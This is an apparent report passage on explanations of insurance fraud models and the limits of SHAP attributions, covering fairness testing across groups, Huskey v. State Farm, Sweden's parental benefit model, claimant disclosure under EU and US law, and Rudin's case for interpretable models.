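Fluent text from a language model may be harder to doubt than a chart of feature attributions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or logically consistent.

In a large simulation of clinical work, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance on AI advice among users who included medical professionals. Written explanations could help when combined with images that highlighted the relevant areas of a scan. Explanations were most useful when correct advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice came with a visibly wrong one. If a language model wrote equally convincing text for every fraud flag, investigators could not use the quality of the explanation to spot wrong flags.

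*Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to stop people from rejecting good advice while not encouraging them to accept bad advice. For an insurer, this would mean giving more reasons to a sceptical investigator with 20 years of experience than to a new colleague who accepts every flag. But the sceptic may be right, so the insurer should check how often the investigator's objections to the model turn out to be correct before trying to raise their trust.

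An insurer could also use disagreement to decide which cases need human attention. In the simulated payments described earlier, whenever Sharma's language model agent overruled the classifier, it declared a suspicious payment honest, and it was usually wrong. The agent could also refer cases to a person but never did. Sharma therefore tried a rule that referred a case whenever the agent disagreed with a classifier score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65.

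The rule sent two of the 60 cases to a person, and the agent had been wrong about both. But the rule missed the agent's other 19 errors, mostly because the agent and the classifier agreed or the score was close to 0.5. Sharma also designed the rule after seeing the errors, so it might do worse on new cases. A human reviewer would still have to find most of the agent's mistakes among cases that came with a coherent explanation and no warning.

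## Can explanations reveal unfair discrimination?

A claim handler who reviews flags one at a time may notice that the model is wrong about a customer, but is unlikely to notice that it flags honest customers from one ethnic group more often than honest customers from other groups, because this pattern is visible only across many claims. Each of those flags could come with an accurate and reasonable explanation, such as a late report or a missing invoice.

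A fraud classifier can discriminate in two ways. It can use ethnicity or another forbidden characteristic as a feature, which a complete list of its features would show. It can also use only permitted features and still burden one group more than others, even if nobody intended this. American law calls this disparate impact, and it is much harder to see in an explanation.

### How ethnicity stays in the data

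Deleting the ethnicity column doesn't remove information about ethnicity from the data, because other features can act as proxies for it. The best-known proxy is the postcode, since people of the same ethnicity often live near each other. One expert interviewed by van den Berg and colleagues called area codes "a no go" for fraud detection, although Dutch insurers may use them to set premiums.

Weak proxies can also add up to a strong one. Suppose a fifth of an insurer's customers belong to a minority, and each of three features has a value three times as common among them as among other customers. A customer with one of these values has a 43% chance of belonging to the minority. If the features are otherwise unrelated, a customer with all three has an 87% chance. A model trained on past investigations that focused on the minority can use such combinations to reproduce that focus.

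A feature list can expose a proxy if the proxy's name shows its link to a protected group. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) in a lawsuit against the American insurer State Farm describes a hiring model that Amazon abandoned in 2017. The model penalised résumés containing the word "women's", and anyone who saw that word in a feature list would suspect a problem.

Other proxies are hidden in ordinary fields. One Dutch insurer bans 25 discriminatory attributes from its models. Its fraud model left out country of origin but used marital status, which had three possible values: "yes", "no" and "yes, married outside of the Netherlands". The third could reveal a customer's foreign background, so the company reduced the field to yes or no.

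A bias detector that the company had built to look for proxies found the problem. A SHAP chart could easily have missed it. If the chart had a single bar for marital status, it would have shown only a permitted feature. If it had a bar for each value, the bar for the third value would have looked suspicious, but it might have ranked too low to appear, because average SHAP values hide effects on a small number of customers.

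The chief analytics officer who described the case said the field could "potentially" be a proxy for ethnicity, but gave no figures on whether the model had flagged more customers with a foreign background. To find out, the company would have had to compare how often the model flagged customers with and without a foreign background.

### Disparities that attributions miss

Even a correct chart of every feature can look the same for a fair model and an unfair one. Suppose a model gives every claim a score of 0.05 and adds 0.30 if the customer paid the garage in cash. The insurer flags scores of 0.30 or more and uses the model in two regions, each with 10,000 honest claims.

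| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority customers | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Of these, paid in cash and flagged | 800 (10%) | 400 (5%) |
| Minority customers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, paid in cash and flagged | 200 (10%) | 600 (30%) |

In both regions, 10% of customers paid in cash. SHAP therefore gives cash payment the same attributions in both, 0.27 for those who paid in cash and −0.03 for everyone else. But in region B, an honest minority customer is six times as likely to be flagged as an honest majority customer. The chart can't show this disparity because the calculation doesn't use customers' ethnicity.

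A disparity can also be spread over many features. Suppose another model checks claims for 20 warning signs and adds 0.02 to the score for each one it finds, and the insurer flags claims with at least ten. Among honest customers, each sign appears in 30% of majority claims and 40% of minority claims, independently of the others. The insurer then flags 5% of honest majority customers and 24% of honest minority customers. No single sign stands out, and removing one would still leave flag rates of 3% and 19%.

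Adding ethnicity to the data and running SHAP again doesn't establish whether the classifier discriminates unfairly. Interventional SHAP would assign ethnicity no importance because the model doesn't use it, while conditional SHAP could assign it some because it divides importance among correlated features.

Sometimes discrimination comes from what the model learns to predict. The complaint against State Farm describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed more care. The algorithm had learned from past health care spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so at the same risk score they were much sicker than white patients. A list of features wouldn't reveal this. Fraud labels carry a similar risk, since they depend on whom the insurer chose to investigate. Using a model that people can read directly doesn't remove the risk, as Amsterdam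 found with a welfare model.

### Comparing flags and errors between groups

A more direct test is to compare the model's results across groups. Analysts can compare flag rates (the share of each group that the model flags), precision (the share of flagged customers in each group who committed fraud), or false-positive rates (the share of each group's honest customers that the model flags).

These measures can point in opposite directions. In the next example, both groups have 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent.

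| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 100 | 250 |
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 20 | 60 |
| Flag rate | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| False-positive rate | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Precision | 20% | 24% |

This model is more than twice as likely to flag honest customers in group 2 as those in group 1, even though the two groups commit fraud equally often. It also misses 80 of the 100 frauds in group 1, compared with 40 in group 2. An insurer could still defend the model because its flags are more often right for group 2.

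To compare flag rates, the insurer needs to know each customer's group. Many insurers don't record ethnicity, and the complaint against State Farm suggests testing by census tract (a small statistical area) or inferring customers' demographics from other data. Wrong guesses tend to hide part of a disparity. In region B, if a fifth of the customers the insurer classified as minority were actually in the majority, the measured flag rate for the minority would be 25% instead of 30%.

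To calculate precision and false-positive rates, the insurer also needs the outcomes of investigations. When fraud is rare, nearly everyone in a group is honest, so the insurer can estimate the false-positive rate by dividing the number of honest people flagged by the size of the group. But to learn whether one group commits more fraud, or whose fraud the model misses, it has to investigate a random sample of claims, not just the flagged ones. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten frauds, too few for a useful comparison between groups.

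Nearly a third of the American health insurers surveyed by the NAIC don't regularly check their models for bias or discrimination, according to Bailey in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*.

### *Huskey v. State Farm*

An American lawsuit about fraud screening began with a group comparison made without access to the insurer's models. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, and Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner there, joined her in 2023. They allege that State Farm uses algorithms to separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones, and that Black homeowners face more scrutiny than white homeowners as a result.

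Wynn's case comes close to a controlled comparison. According to the complaint, a storm in March 2022 damaged her townhouse and her white neighbour's, and both owners were insured with State Farm and claimed on the same day. Wynn says State Farm asked her for documents and inspections it didn't require from her neighbour, and that her claim took about three months longer. Two claims can't establish a pattern, so the complaint also relies on a 2021 survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

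| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Asked for more documents | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The complaint puts the probability that such differences arose by chance at less than 5% for the first comparison, 1% for the second and 10% for the third. The third comparison is also unclear, because it contrasts "three or more" contacts with "one-to-three", so exactly three contacts would fit both categories. According to NYU Law, a centre at the university and the law firm Fairmark conducted the survey with the polling company YouGov. The centre and Fairmark also represent the plaintiffs.

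The survey covered delays and paperwork but not whether an algorithm had flagged the claim. Prejudice among claim handlers or differences in the type of damage could produce similar percentages, although the complaint calls State Farm's tools the only plausible cause of the disparities.

NPR Illinois (2022) reported that State Farm said the suit "does not reflect the values we hold". In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) argued that the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination in services connected with housing doesn't cover the handling of insurance claims.

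In September 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed the claim under that part of the act to proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023). It dismissed two other claims, one because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that State Farm made their homes unavailable, and the other because an earlier ruling had found that insurance isn't financial assistance for housing.

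A disparate-impact case must identify a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal connection between them. The court found all three plausible. It noted that the complaint didn't indicate whether the survey had controlled for anything besides race, but at this stage it had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that State Farm discriminated, or even that its tools work as the plaintiffs allege.

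The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A February 2024 order in the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* limited the first phase to any algorithmic tools State Farm uses to sort claims. The judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He left data on all customers' claims, which a full comparison between groups would need, for a second phase.

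The plaintiffs also sought evidence from companies including the software suppliers Salesforce and Duck Creek. The court paused those requests in April 2024 while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. It granted the order in January 2025, according to its *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025), but left open the possibility of reconsidering it. The court also denied most of the plaintiffs' request to compel State Farm to hand over more evidence.

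Bailey writes that a judge refused to dismiss the case in March, but the docket lists the ruling on State Farm's motion under September 2023. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, and the court had not decided whether State Farm discriminated. The plaintiffs want money. They also want a court order requiring State Farm to monitor or audit its algorithms, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a summary by their lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight.

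If State Farm uses such tools, explanations could help with the question of causation by showing which features raised Wynn's score, if she had one. But the court would still need to know whether those features raise Black customers' scores more often, and whether high scores lead to the extra paperwork.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

Journalists in Sweden had better data on outcomes, but no access to the model. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child, and it used a machine learning model to decide which applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a non-profit newsroom, investigated the model with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. This benefit is public insurance, and the data record mistakes in applications without distinguishing fraud from honest errors.

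Over three years, the agency rejected nearly all of the journalists' requests for information. It wouldn't disclose the model's code or features, or even how many people the model had flagged, saying that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. It also said that facts it had already published in its annual reports were confidential.

The journalists eventually got data from the agency's supervisor, ISF, which had concluded in 2018 that the model didn't treat applicants equally. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random. The random sample let them estimate how often each group made mistakes.

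| Group compared | Selected by the model | Selected despite no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 1.5 times as often | 1.7 times |
| Foreign with Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Without with a university degree | 3.3 times | More than 3 times |
| Below with above median income | 3.0 times | More than 3 times |

In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so a higher rate of mistakes can't explain why the model selected more women. For people with a foreign background, the measures conflicted, as in the earlier example. The model's precision was 1.2 times as high for them as for people with a Swedish background, but it also wrongly selected more of them.

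Whether such a model passes depends largely on the choice of test. Lighthouse Reports ran the same data through the agency's fairness procedure. A group fails the first step if its share of the people selected is more than double or less than half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Only the comparison by education failed this step, and it passed the second, so the agency would have had no reason to change the model. A model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass the first step.

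The agency didn't dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being selected isn't a disadvantage, since a person makes the final decision. But parents may have to wait for their money during an investigation, and some told the journalists that they couldn't pay for essentials.

The data were already seven years old when the analysis appeared, and the journalists couldn't combine characteristics to see, for example, how the model treated women with a foreign background. They also couldn't say why the model selected some groups more often, because they never saw the features.

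Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, then opened an inspection, citing the Lighthouse article in its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The agency stopped using the model during the inspection, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY closed the case in November 2025 without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because it was no longer in use. The agency said it had stopped using the model to check whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. It has no plans to resume, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

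### From a disparity to its cause

Once a group comparison has found a disparity, attributions can help locate its source. Because SHAP values add up to the score, the analyst can average each feature's SHAP values for each group and compare the averages. In region B, the average attribution for cash payment is 0.06 for minority customers and −0.015 for majority customers. The difference of 0.075 equals the whole gap between the groups' average scores, so cash payment is the only feature responsible.

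In the model with 20 warning signs, the same calculation divides a gap of 0.04 into 20 equal parts of 0.002, so there is no single feature for the insurer to remove. The average also makes the disparity look small, although honest minority customers are about five times as likely to be flagged. This is possible because the attributions explain scores, but a customer is flagged only if their score crosses the threshold.

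If the insurer removes cash payment and retrains the model, other features may have the same effect, so the insurer has to compare the groups again. It may also want to keep the feature because it believes that people who pay in cash commit more fraud. A random sample of claims could show whether this is true, but the insurer would still have to justify wrongly putting more minority customers under suspicion. An attribution only identifies the feature that needs this justification.

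## Which decisions can rest on an explanation, and what must be disclosed?

An insurer needs more justification for actions that could do the claimant more harm. An attribution can be reason enough to request a photograph, which takes an honest customer a few minutes. It is not reason enough to enter her in a shared fraud register, which can affect how other insurers treat her for years.

### From payment to the police

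The table orders an insurer's possible actions by how much they burden an honest claimant.

| Action | What an honest claimant loses | What the insurer needs | Use of an attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Nothing | A loss that the policy covers | None |
| Ask for a document | Some time | A relevant question | Suggests which document |
| Refer to an investigator | Weeks of waiting, some privacy | A specific doubt that the file leaves open | Suggests where to look |
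| Refuse because of fraud | The payment | Proof of deliberate deception | None |
| Enter in a fraud register | Cover from other insurers | Firmly established facts and a proportionate entry | None |
| Report to the police | Peace of mind, possibly her liberty | A reasonable suspicion based on facts | None |

Policies usually oblige customers to cooperate, so an insurer can ask for a document without suspecting anyone, but it needs stronger grounds to investigate. The Dutch insurers' code of conduct on personal investigations allows methods such as covert observation only if an ordinary check of the facts leaves the insurer unable to decide or raises a reasonable suspicion of fraud.

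An insurer can refuse a claim without alleging fraud, for instance because the policy excludes the damage. If it alleges fraud, it generally must prove that the claimant deliberately deceived it. English courts ask whether this is more likely than not, and look for convincing evidence because the accusation is serious. Some American states require "clear and convincing" evidence. Dutch courts require more than a reasonable suspicion, though not a conviction, before an insurer can enter someone in the register it shares with other insurers. The insurer must also weigh the harm to the person, and the entry can last up to eight years.

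An American insurer may have to report a claim to the authorities before it has enough evidence to refuse it. Most states require insurers to report a claim once they reasonably believe it is fraudulent, and protect insurers that do so in good faith. A flag alone is hardly enough to support that belief, since most flagged claims are honest.

A calculation shows why the standard should generally rise with the burden. Let H be the harm of acting against an honest claimant and B the benefit of acting against a fraudster. Acting does more good than harm if the probability of fraud is above H/(H + B). The amounts below are hypothetical.

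| Action | H | B | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photograph | €10 | €300 | 3% |
| Refer to an investigator | €500 | €1,500 | 25% |
| Refuse a claim for €2,400 | €7,200 | €2,400 | 75% |
| Enter in the register | €19,000 | €1,000 | 95% |

With these amounts, a flag with a precision of 12% justifies asking for a photograph but not opening an investigation. The handler would need further evidence, such as an evasive answer, before referring the file to investigators. An insurer that counted only its own costs would set the minimum precision for every action too low.

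Even a very accurate model wouldn't remove the need for evidence. Suppose 97 of every 100 claims with a certain score are fraudulent. If the insurer refused all 100 because of the score, three honest people would be denied money they were owed, and none could show that she was an exception. Lawyers call this the problem of naked statistical evidence, and courts are reluctant to decide against someone on statistics alone.

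Witnesses and documents are also wrong sometimes, perhaps more than 3% of the time, but a claimant can question a witness or show that an invoice is genuine. She can't do anything comparable about the behaviour of other people with similar claims.

### One claim, two endings

The driver with the scraped car has a policy that began on 1 April. She says that someone scraped the car on 3 May, and she reported it on 24 May. Her claim scores 0.81. SHAP attributes 0.20 of the score to the late report, 0.15 to the new policy and 0.10 to the garage, which also appears in two earlier fraud cases.

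Each of these attributions gives the handler something to check. He can ask why she waited three weeks, and whether she has a photograph showing the car was undamaged when the policy began. He can also call the garage to confirm that it repaired this car.

In one ending, she was abroad for most of May and sends her boarding passes and a photograph from 20 April showing the door intact. The garage confirms the repair, and the insurer pays. In the other, an investigator finds an advertisement from 12 February offering her car for sale, with the same scrape on the door. An expert finds that the pictures match, and the claimant can't explain why. The insurer now has evidence that she claimed for damage older than her policy and gave a false date.

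The score and the attributions are the same in both endings. The insurer's case in the second file depends entirely on the advertisement, and deleting the attributions would not weaken that case.

A letter refusing the claim because "you reported the damage late and your policy is new" would leave her nothing to contest, since both facts are true. Late reporting is sometimes a legal ground for refusal, but under Dutch law and in most American states the insurer usually has to show that the delay harmed its interests, for example because it could no longer inspect the car. An attribution of 0.20 shows only that the delay raised the score.

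The insurer can rely on an explanation more readily when it helps the claimant. If the handler finds that a colleague typed the wrong accident date, he can correct it, rerun the model and drop the flag if the new score is below the threshold. If dropping the flag was a mistake, the insurer bears the loss.

### New rules for all claims

Insurers can also act on a global explanation, and a rule built on one affects thousands of people. If late reporting ranks near the top in feature importance, a manager might propose sending every late claim to an investigator. In the earlier portfolio of 10,000 claims, 1,000 were late and 120 of those were fraudulent. The rule would put 880 honest customers under investigation and still miss 480 of the 600 frauds.

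A narrower rule that referred only late claims on new policies would have a precision of 40% instead of 12%. Of the 200 such claims in that portfolio, 80 were fraudulent, so the rule would burden 120 honest customers. The manager couldn't have learned this from the ranking, which doesn't show how the two features combine.

Even the narrower rule is based on old labels, which may reflect whom the insurer chose to investigate in the past. For a few months, the insurer could apply the rule to a random half of the claims that meet its conditions. It could then compare how much fraud it found in each half, how long honest customers waited, and whether any group of customers bore more of the burden.

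Some proposals change what customers must do, such as requiring a police report for every theft. The insurer has to put such a duty into the policy before the loss, and consumer law may void an unreasonable one. A feature importance ranking doesn't show whether honest customers can obtain the report.

By contrast, a data scientist who sees a suspiciously important feature can check it for data leakage without further evidence, because the check doesn't affect any claimant.

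### What European insurance supervisors expect

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) is the most specific European text on explaining insurers' models. It sets no new requirements and covers only AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk.

EIOPA mainly expects insurers to be able to "meaningfully" explain the outcomes of their systems, in proportion to the risk. They can use an inherently explainable model, or use a complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional model. They may also use tools such as LIME and SHAP, provided that they document and address the tools' assumptions and limitations. For a fraud model explained with SHAP, this would sensibly include the choice of background claims, the treatment of correlated features and the scale of the attributions. If an insurer can't fully explain a system and has no suitable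 alternative, EIOPA expects it to compensate where necessary, for example with more human oversight.

Explanations should also suit their recipients. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive, global explanation of how the system works. Customers who ask should get a simple, non-technical explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them. Sending the driver a SHAP chart would not meet this expectation. Customers should also be able to complain, and an insurer's ordinary complaints procedure would normally be enough for this.

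The expectation about customers applies only when they make a request. The insurer should tell customers when they are interacting with an AI system, but a driver who speaks only to a claim handler may not know that a model scored her claim, and so have no reason to ask.

An insurer that buys its fraud model from a vendor remains responsible for it. EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits and testing for cases where the vendor keeps the details secret. This would be a problem for a company like the American health insurer that listed its fraud model as "unknown".

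The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) warned in *EIOPA Consultation*, its response to the draft, that the term "meaningfully explainable" was open to interpretation. It also asked for guidance on systems that settle non-life claims, because these can have "life-altering financial consequences". The final text still doesn't define a meaningful explanation, so national supervisors may apply it differently. EIOPA plans to look at their practices in August 2027, two years after publication.

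### Data-protection rights

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision about a claimant, she can usually give her view, contest the decision and demand human review. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

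These rules can apply to insurers even when a person always makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this is so when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide about a contract.

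If the same reasoning applies within an insurer, whether a score is in effect the decision depends on how staff use it. It is if handlers refuse nearly every claim that scores above 0.9, but not if investigators gather their own evidence and clear most flagged claims. The SCHUFA case concerned credit, so it is less clear whether a flag that only delays payment affects a claimant significantly enough for that reasoning to apply.

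In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025, case C-203/22), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but the explanation doesn't have to include the algorithm either.

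The court also suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with a police report, the system would not have selected your claim". It is less clear that a list of SHAP values would be enough. The explanation is meant to let the person "understand and challenge" the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), and SHAP values don't reliably show what would change the decision.

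If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. But the GDPR lets countries limit access when this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime, which can cover an open fraud investigation.

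The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider reform of digital law. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### Insurance fraud under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its most demanding rules on systems it classifies as high-risk. Commentators disagree on whether these include insurance fraud detection. Under the text of the Act, a private insurer's system that only scores claims for fraud is not high-risk.

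Annex III of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in part, lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that assess creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Another covers "risk assessment and pricing" in life and health insurance. No entry covers fraud scoring of private insurance claims, so Annex III does not make it high-risk. Readers sometimes rely on the fraud exception to exempt insurers, but that exception applies to the entry on credit.

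The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this reading. According to the draft, the list is exhaustive, and its insurance entry covers neither car and home insurance nor systems that manage health insurance claims. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself exempt an insurer's high-risk system.

A fraud model can still become part of a high-risk system. If a life or health insurer uses one system both to set premiums and to detect fraud, the system is high-risk unless the fraud component is genuinely separate. The draft also counts a decision to revoke a life or health policy as part of risk assessment, so an insurer that used fraud scores to decide whose health cover to cancel could fall under the high-risk rules.

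For public benefits, by contrast, the European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that flags applications for benefits such as sick pay for possible fraud. The Commission classifies it as high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The Swedish parental benefit model would probably have been high-risk for the same reason. A flag can have the same consequences for a private policyholder, but the Act's list doesn't include that case.

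The classification matters to claimants because the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The driver has no such right and must rely on data-protection and insurance law.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

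A regulation amending the EU AI Act, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new date. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties cover matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, so they don't require disclosure of a fraud score that works in the background.

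### American duties

In the US, the states regulate most insurance. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. Its main point is that a decision made or supported by AI must comply with the same insurance laws as any other. It also calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, including its use in fraud detection, pricing and claims. The programme should include testing for errors and unfair discrimination, checks on vendors, and a process for notifying affected consumers that the insurer uses AI.

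The AI Systems Evaluation Tool helps regulators examine whether insurers do this. Regulators use it to ask how much a company uses AI and how it governs that use, then to request details of high-risk models and their data. The answers go to the regulator, so claimants get no explanation from the tool.

Claimants get more from older laws on unfair claims practices. The NAIC's model act, which most states have followed in some form, treats denying a claim without promptly giving a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis as an unfair practice. Federal rules for most employer health plans require written notice of the specific reasons for a denial and the plan provisions it is based on. The plan must also provide the documents relevant to the claim free of charge if the claimant requests them.

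These laws apply to denials, whether or not a computer was involved. The word "accurate" matters for fraud models because if an insurer denied a claim over its fraud score and then cited a policy clause found afterwards, the letter would misstate the basis of the decision. But a claimant whose claim is only delayed, as Wynn says hers was by three months in the State Farm case, may never receive a denial that the insurer has to explain.

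### The case for withholding detail

Fraudsters can use an explanation to avoid the next flag. Suppose the man who reported his bicycle stolen had invented the theft, and the insurer tells him that it checked the claim because he reported it late and without a police report. Next time, he reports an invented theft the same day. This is easy to do and lowers his score from 0.40 to 0.10, below the threshold of 0.30.

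How much a fraudster gains from learning which features a classifier uses depends on how easily he can change them. He can easily change the date of a report, but filing a false police report is a crime and leaves a record, and a group that always sends its cars to the same garage would have to find another accomplice. An insurer loses more by revealing features that are easy to fake. However, keeping those features secret gives little protection, because organised groups can submit many claims and see which ones the insurer pays immediately.

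Disclosure can also ruin an investigation. If the driver in the second ending had learned early on that the insurer was looking for older pictures of her car, she could have deleted the advertisement. The argument against disclosure weakens once the investigator has secured the evidence.

Attributions can also reveal whether a person's data was used to train the model. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) tested this with card payments. They trained an XGBoost fraud classifier and calculated SHAP values for 2,000 payments it was trained on and 2,000 it wasn't. They then trained a second model to tell the two groups apart from the SHAP values. On 1,200 payments held back for testing, the second model was right 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

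This works because a model that has partly memorised its training data treats those cases differently. Gul and Homayounvala deliberately let the model memorise, and gave the attacker the correct answers for the other 2,800 payments. A real attacker would usually know much less. But in health insurance, just learning that someone's claim was in the data could reveal that she had been ill.

The proposed defence is to add random noise to the SHAP values. The researchers tested it on a different system, which combined three models trained on separate data. The attacker's accuracy on that system was 51.58% without noise and 49.75% with it. In a test of this size, 51.58% is close enough to 50% to be chance, so the experiment shows little about how much the noise helped.

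With the noise added, eight of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten. But by the study's formula, the noise added to each feature would average about 0.67, while the attributions for a payment were limited to a combined length of 0.8. That much noise would obscure most individual explanations, so this defence might suit a global ranking but not a letter to a claimant.

The leak is a stronger reason to avoid publishing full attributions in bulk than to refuse one customer an answer. A sentence about the driver's own claim gives her almost no information about other people's claims.

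### The claimant's case for disclosure

If the insurer keeps its reasons secret to hinder the few fraudsters among the people it flags, the honest majority can't question the delays they face.

The claimant may also be the only person who can spot an error. The handler can't tell from the file that a colleague typed 3 May instead of 23 May, but the claimant would notice at once.

Having to give reasons also affects how the insurer handles claims. Handlers who know that the customer will read and challenge their reasons have to find evidence they can defend. Without that duty, they could rely on a high fraud score to make up for weak evidence.

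### Disclosure in stages

These interests conflict less than they seem to, because the driver needs the evidence about her own claim to contest a refusal, whereas a fraudster wants the model's features, weights and threshold to avoid future flags. The insurer can also disclose more as the risk to the investigation falls and the burden on the claimant rises.

| Stage | The claimant receives | The insurer can hold back |
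|---|---|---|
| Making a claim | Notice that a model helps select claims for checks, and the kinds of data it uses | Weights and threshold |
| During checks | Requests for documents, and the recorded facts of her claim to correct | Score and open lines of inquiry |
| Refusal or register entry | The evidence, the policy clause and how to appeal | Details of the model and of other customers |
| Complaint or lawsuit | A decision by someone who has seen the whole file | Nothing from that reviewer, who can keep secrets confidential |

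In the second ending, the refusal could read: "You told us that the damage happened on 3 May. An advertisement from 12 February shows the same damage. Your policy began on 1 April." The driver can dispute each statement, and a fraudster learns nothing about the model from them. If the insurer had relied heavily on the score, the driver could also ask how the model used her data, and the insurer might be able to answer with a counterfactual, without revealing the weights.

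The insurer can also make its model harder to evade by checking a small random sample of claims with low scores. A fraudster who knew every feature still couldn't be sure of avoiding a check, so the insurer could reveal more about the model with less risk.

The last stage depends on good records. EIOPA expects insurers to keep appropriate records of their training data and methods so that others can reproduce the results. If a court orders an explanation two years after a claim was scored, an insurer without such records may end up explaining a retrained model instead of the one that scored the claim.

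## Are simpler models or outcome tests better grounds for trust?

An insurer that doubts the explanations of its fraud classifier can switch to a model simple enough for people to read, or keep the complex one and check how often its flags are right. It can also use a simple model and check its flags, as Amsterdam did for welfare applications.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions with serious consequences for people should rest on interpretable models rather than black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

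Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even when it matches the model's output, it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, since it could rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

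Her second premise is that interpretable models often predict as well as black boxes when the data are a table of meaningful features. In a 2018 contest to explain models of credit default, she found no difference in performance between the two. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

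Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A finite data set often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

Complicated models also make mistakes in use more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their file. People also can't easily adjust a black box's score for facts the model leaves out. A claim handler who learns that a customer reported late because she was in hospital can take the points for late reporting off a scorecard, but he can't make that adjustment to a model built from several hundred decision trees.

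Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's first premise fits LIME better than TreeSHAP, whose attributions are exact. But even exact attributions leave things out, since two bicycle models, one with a strong interaction and one with none, gave the customer the same attributions. The premise therefore still holds in a weaker form, because a correct explanation may not show how the model treats other claims.

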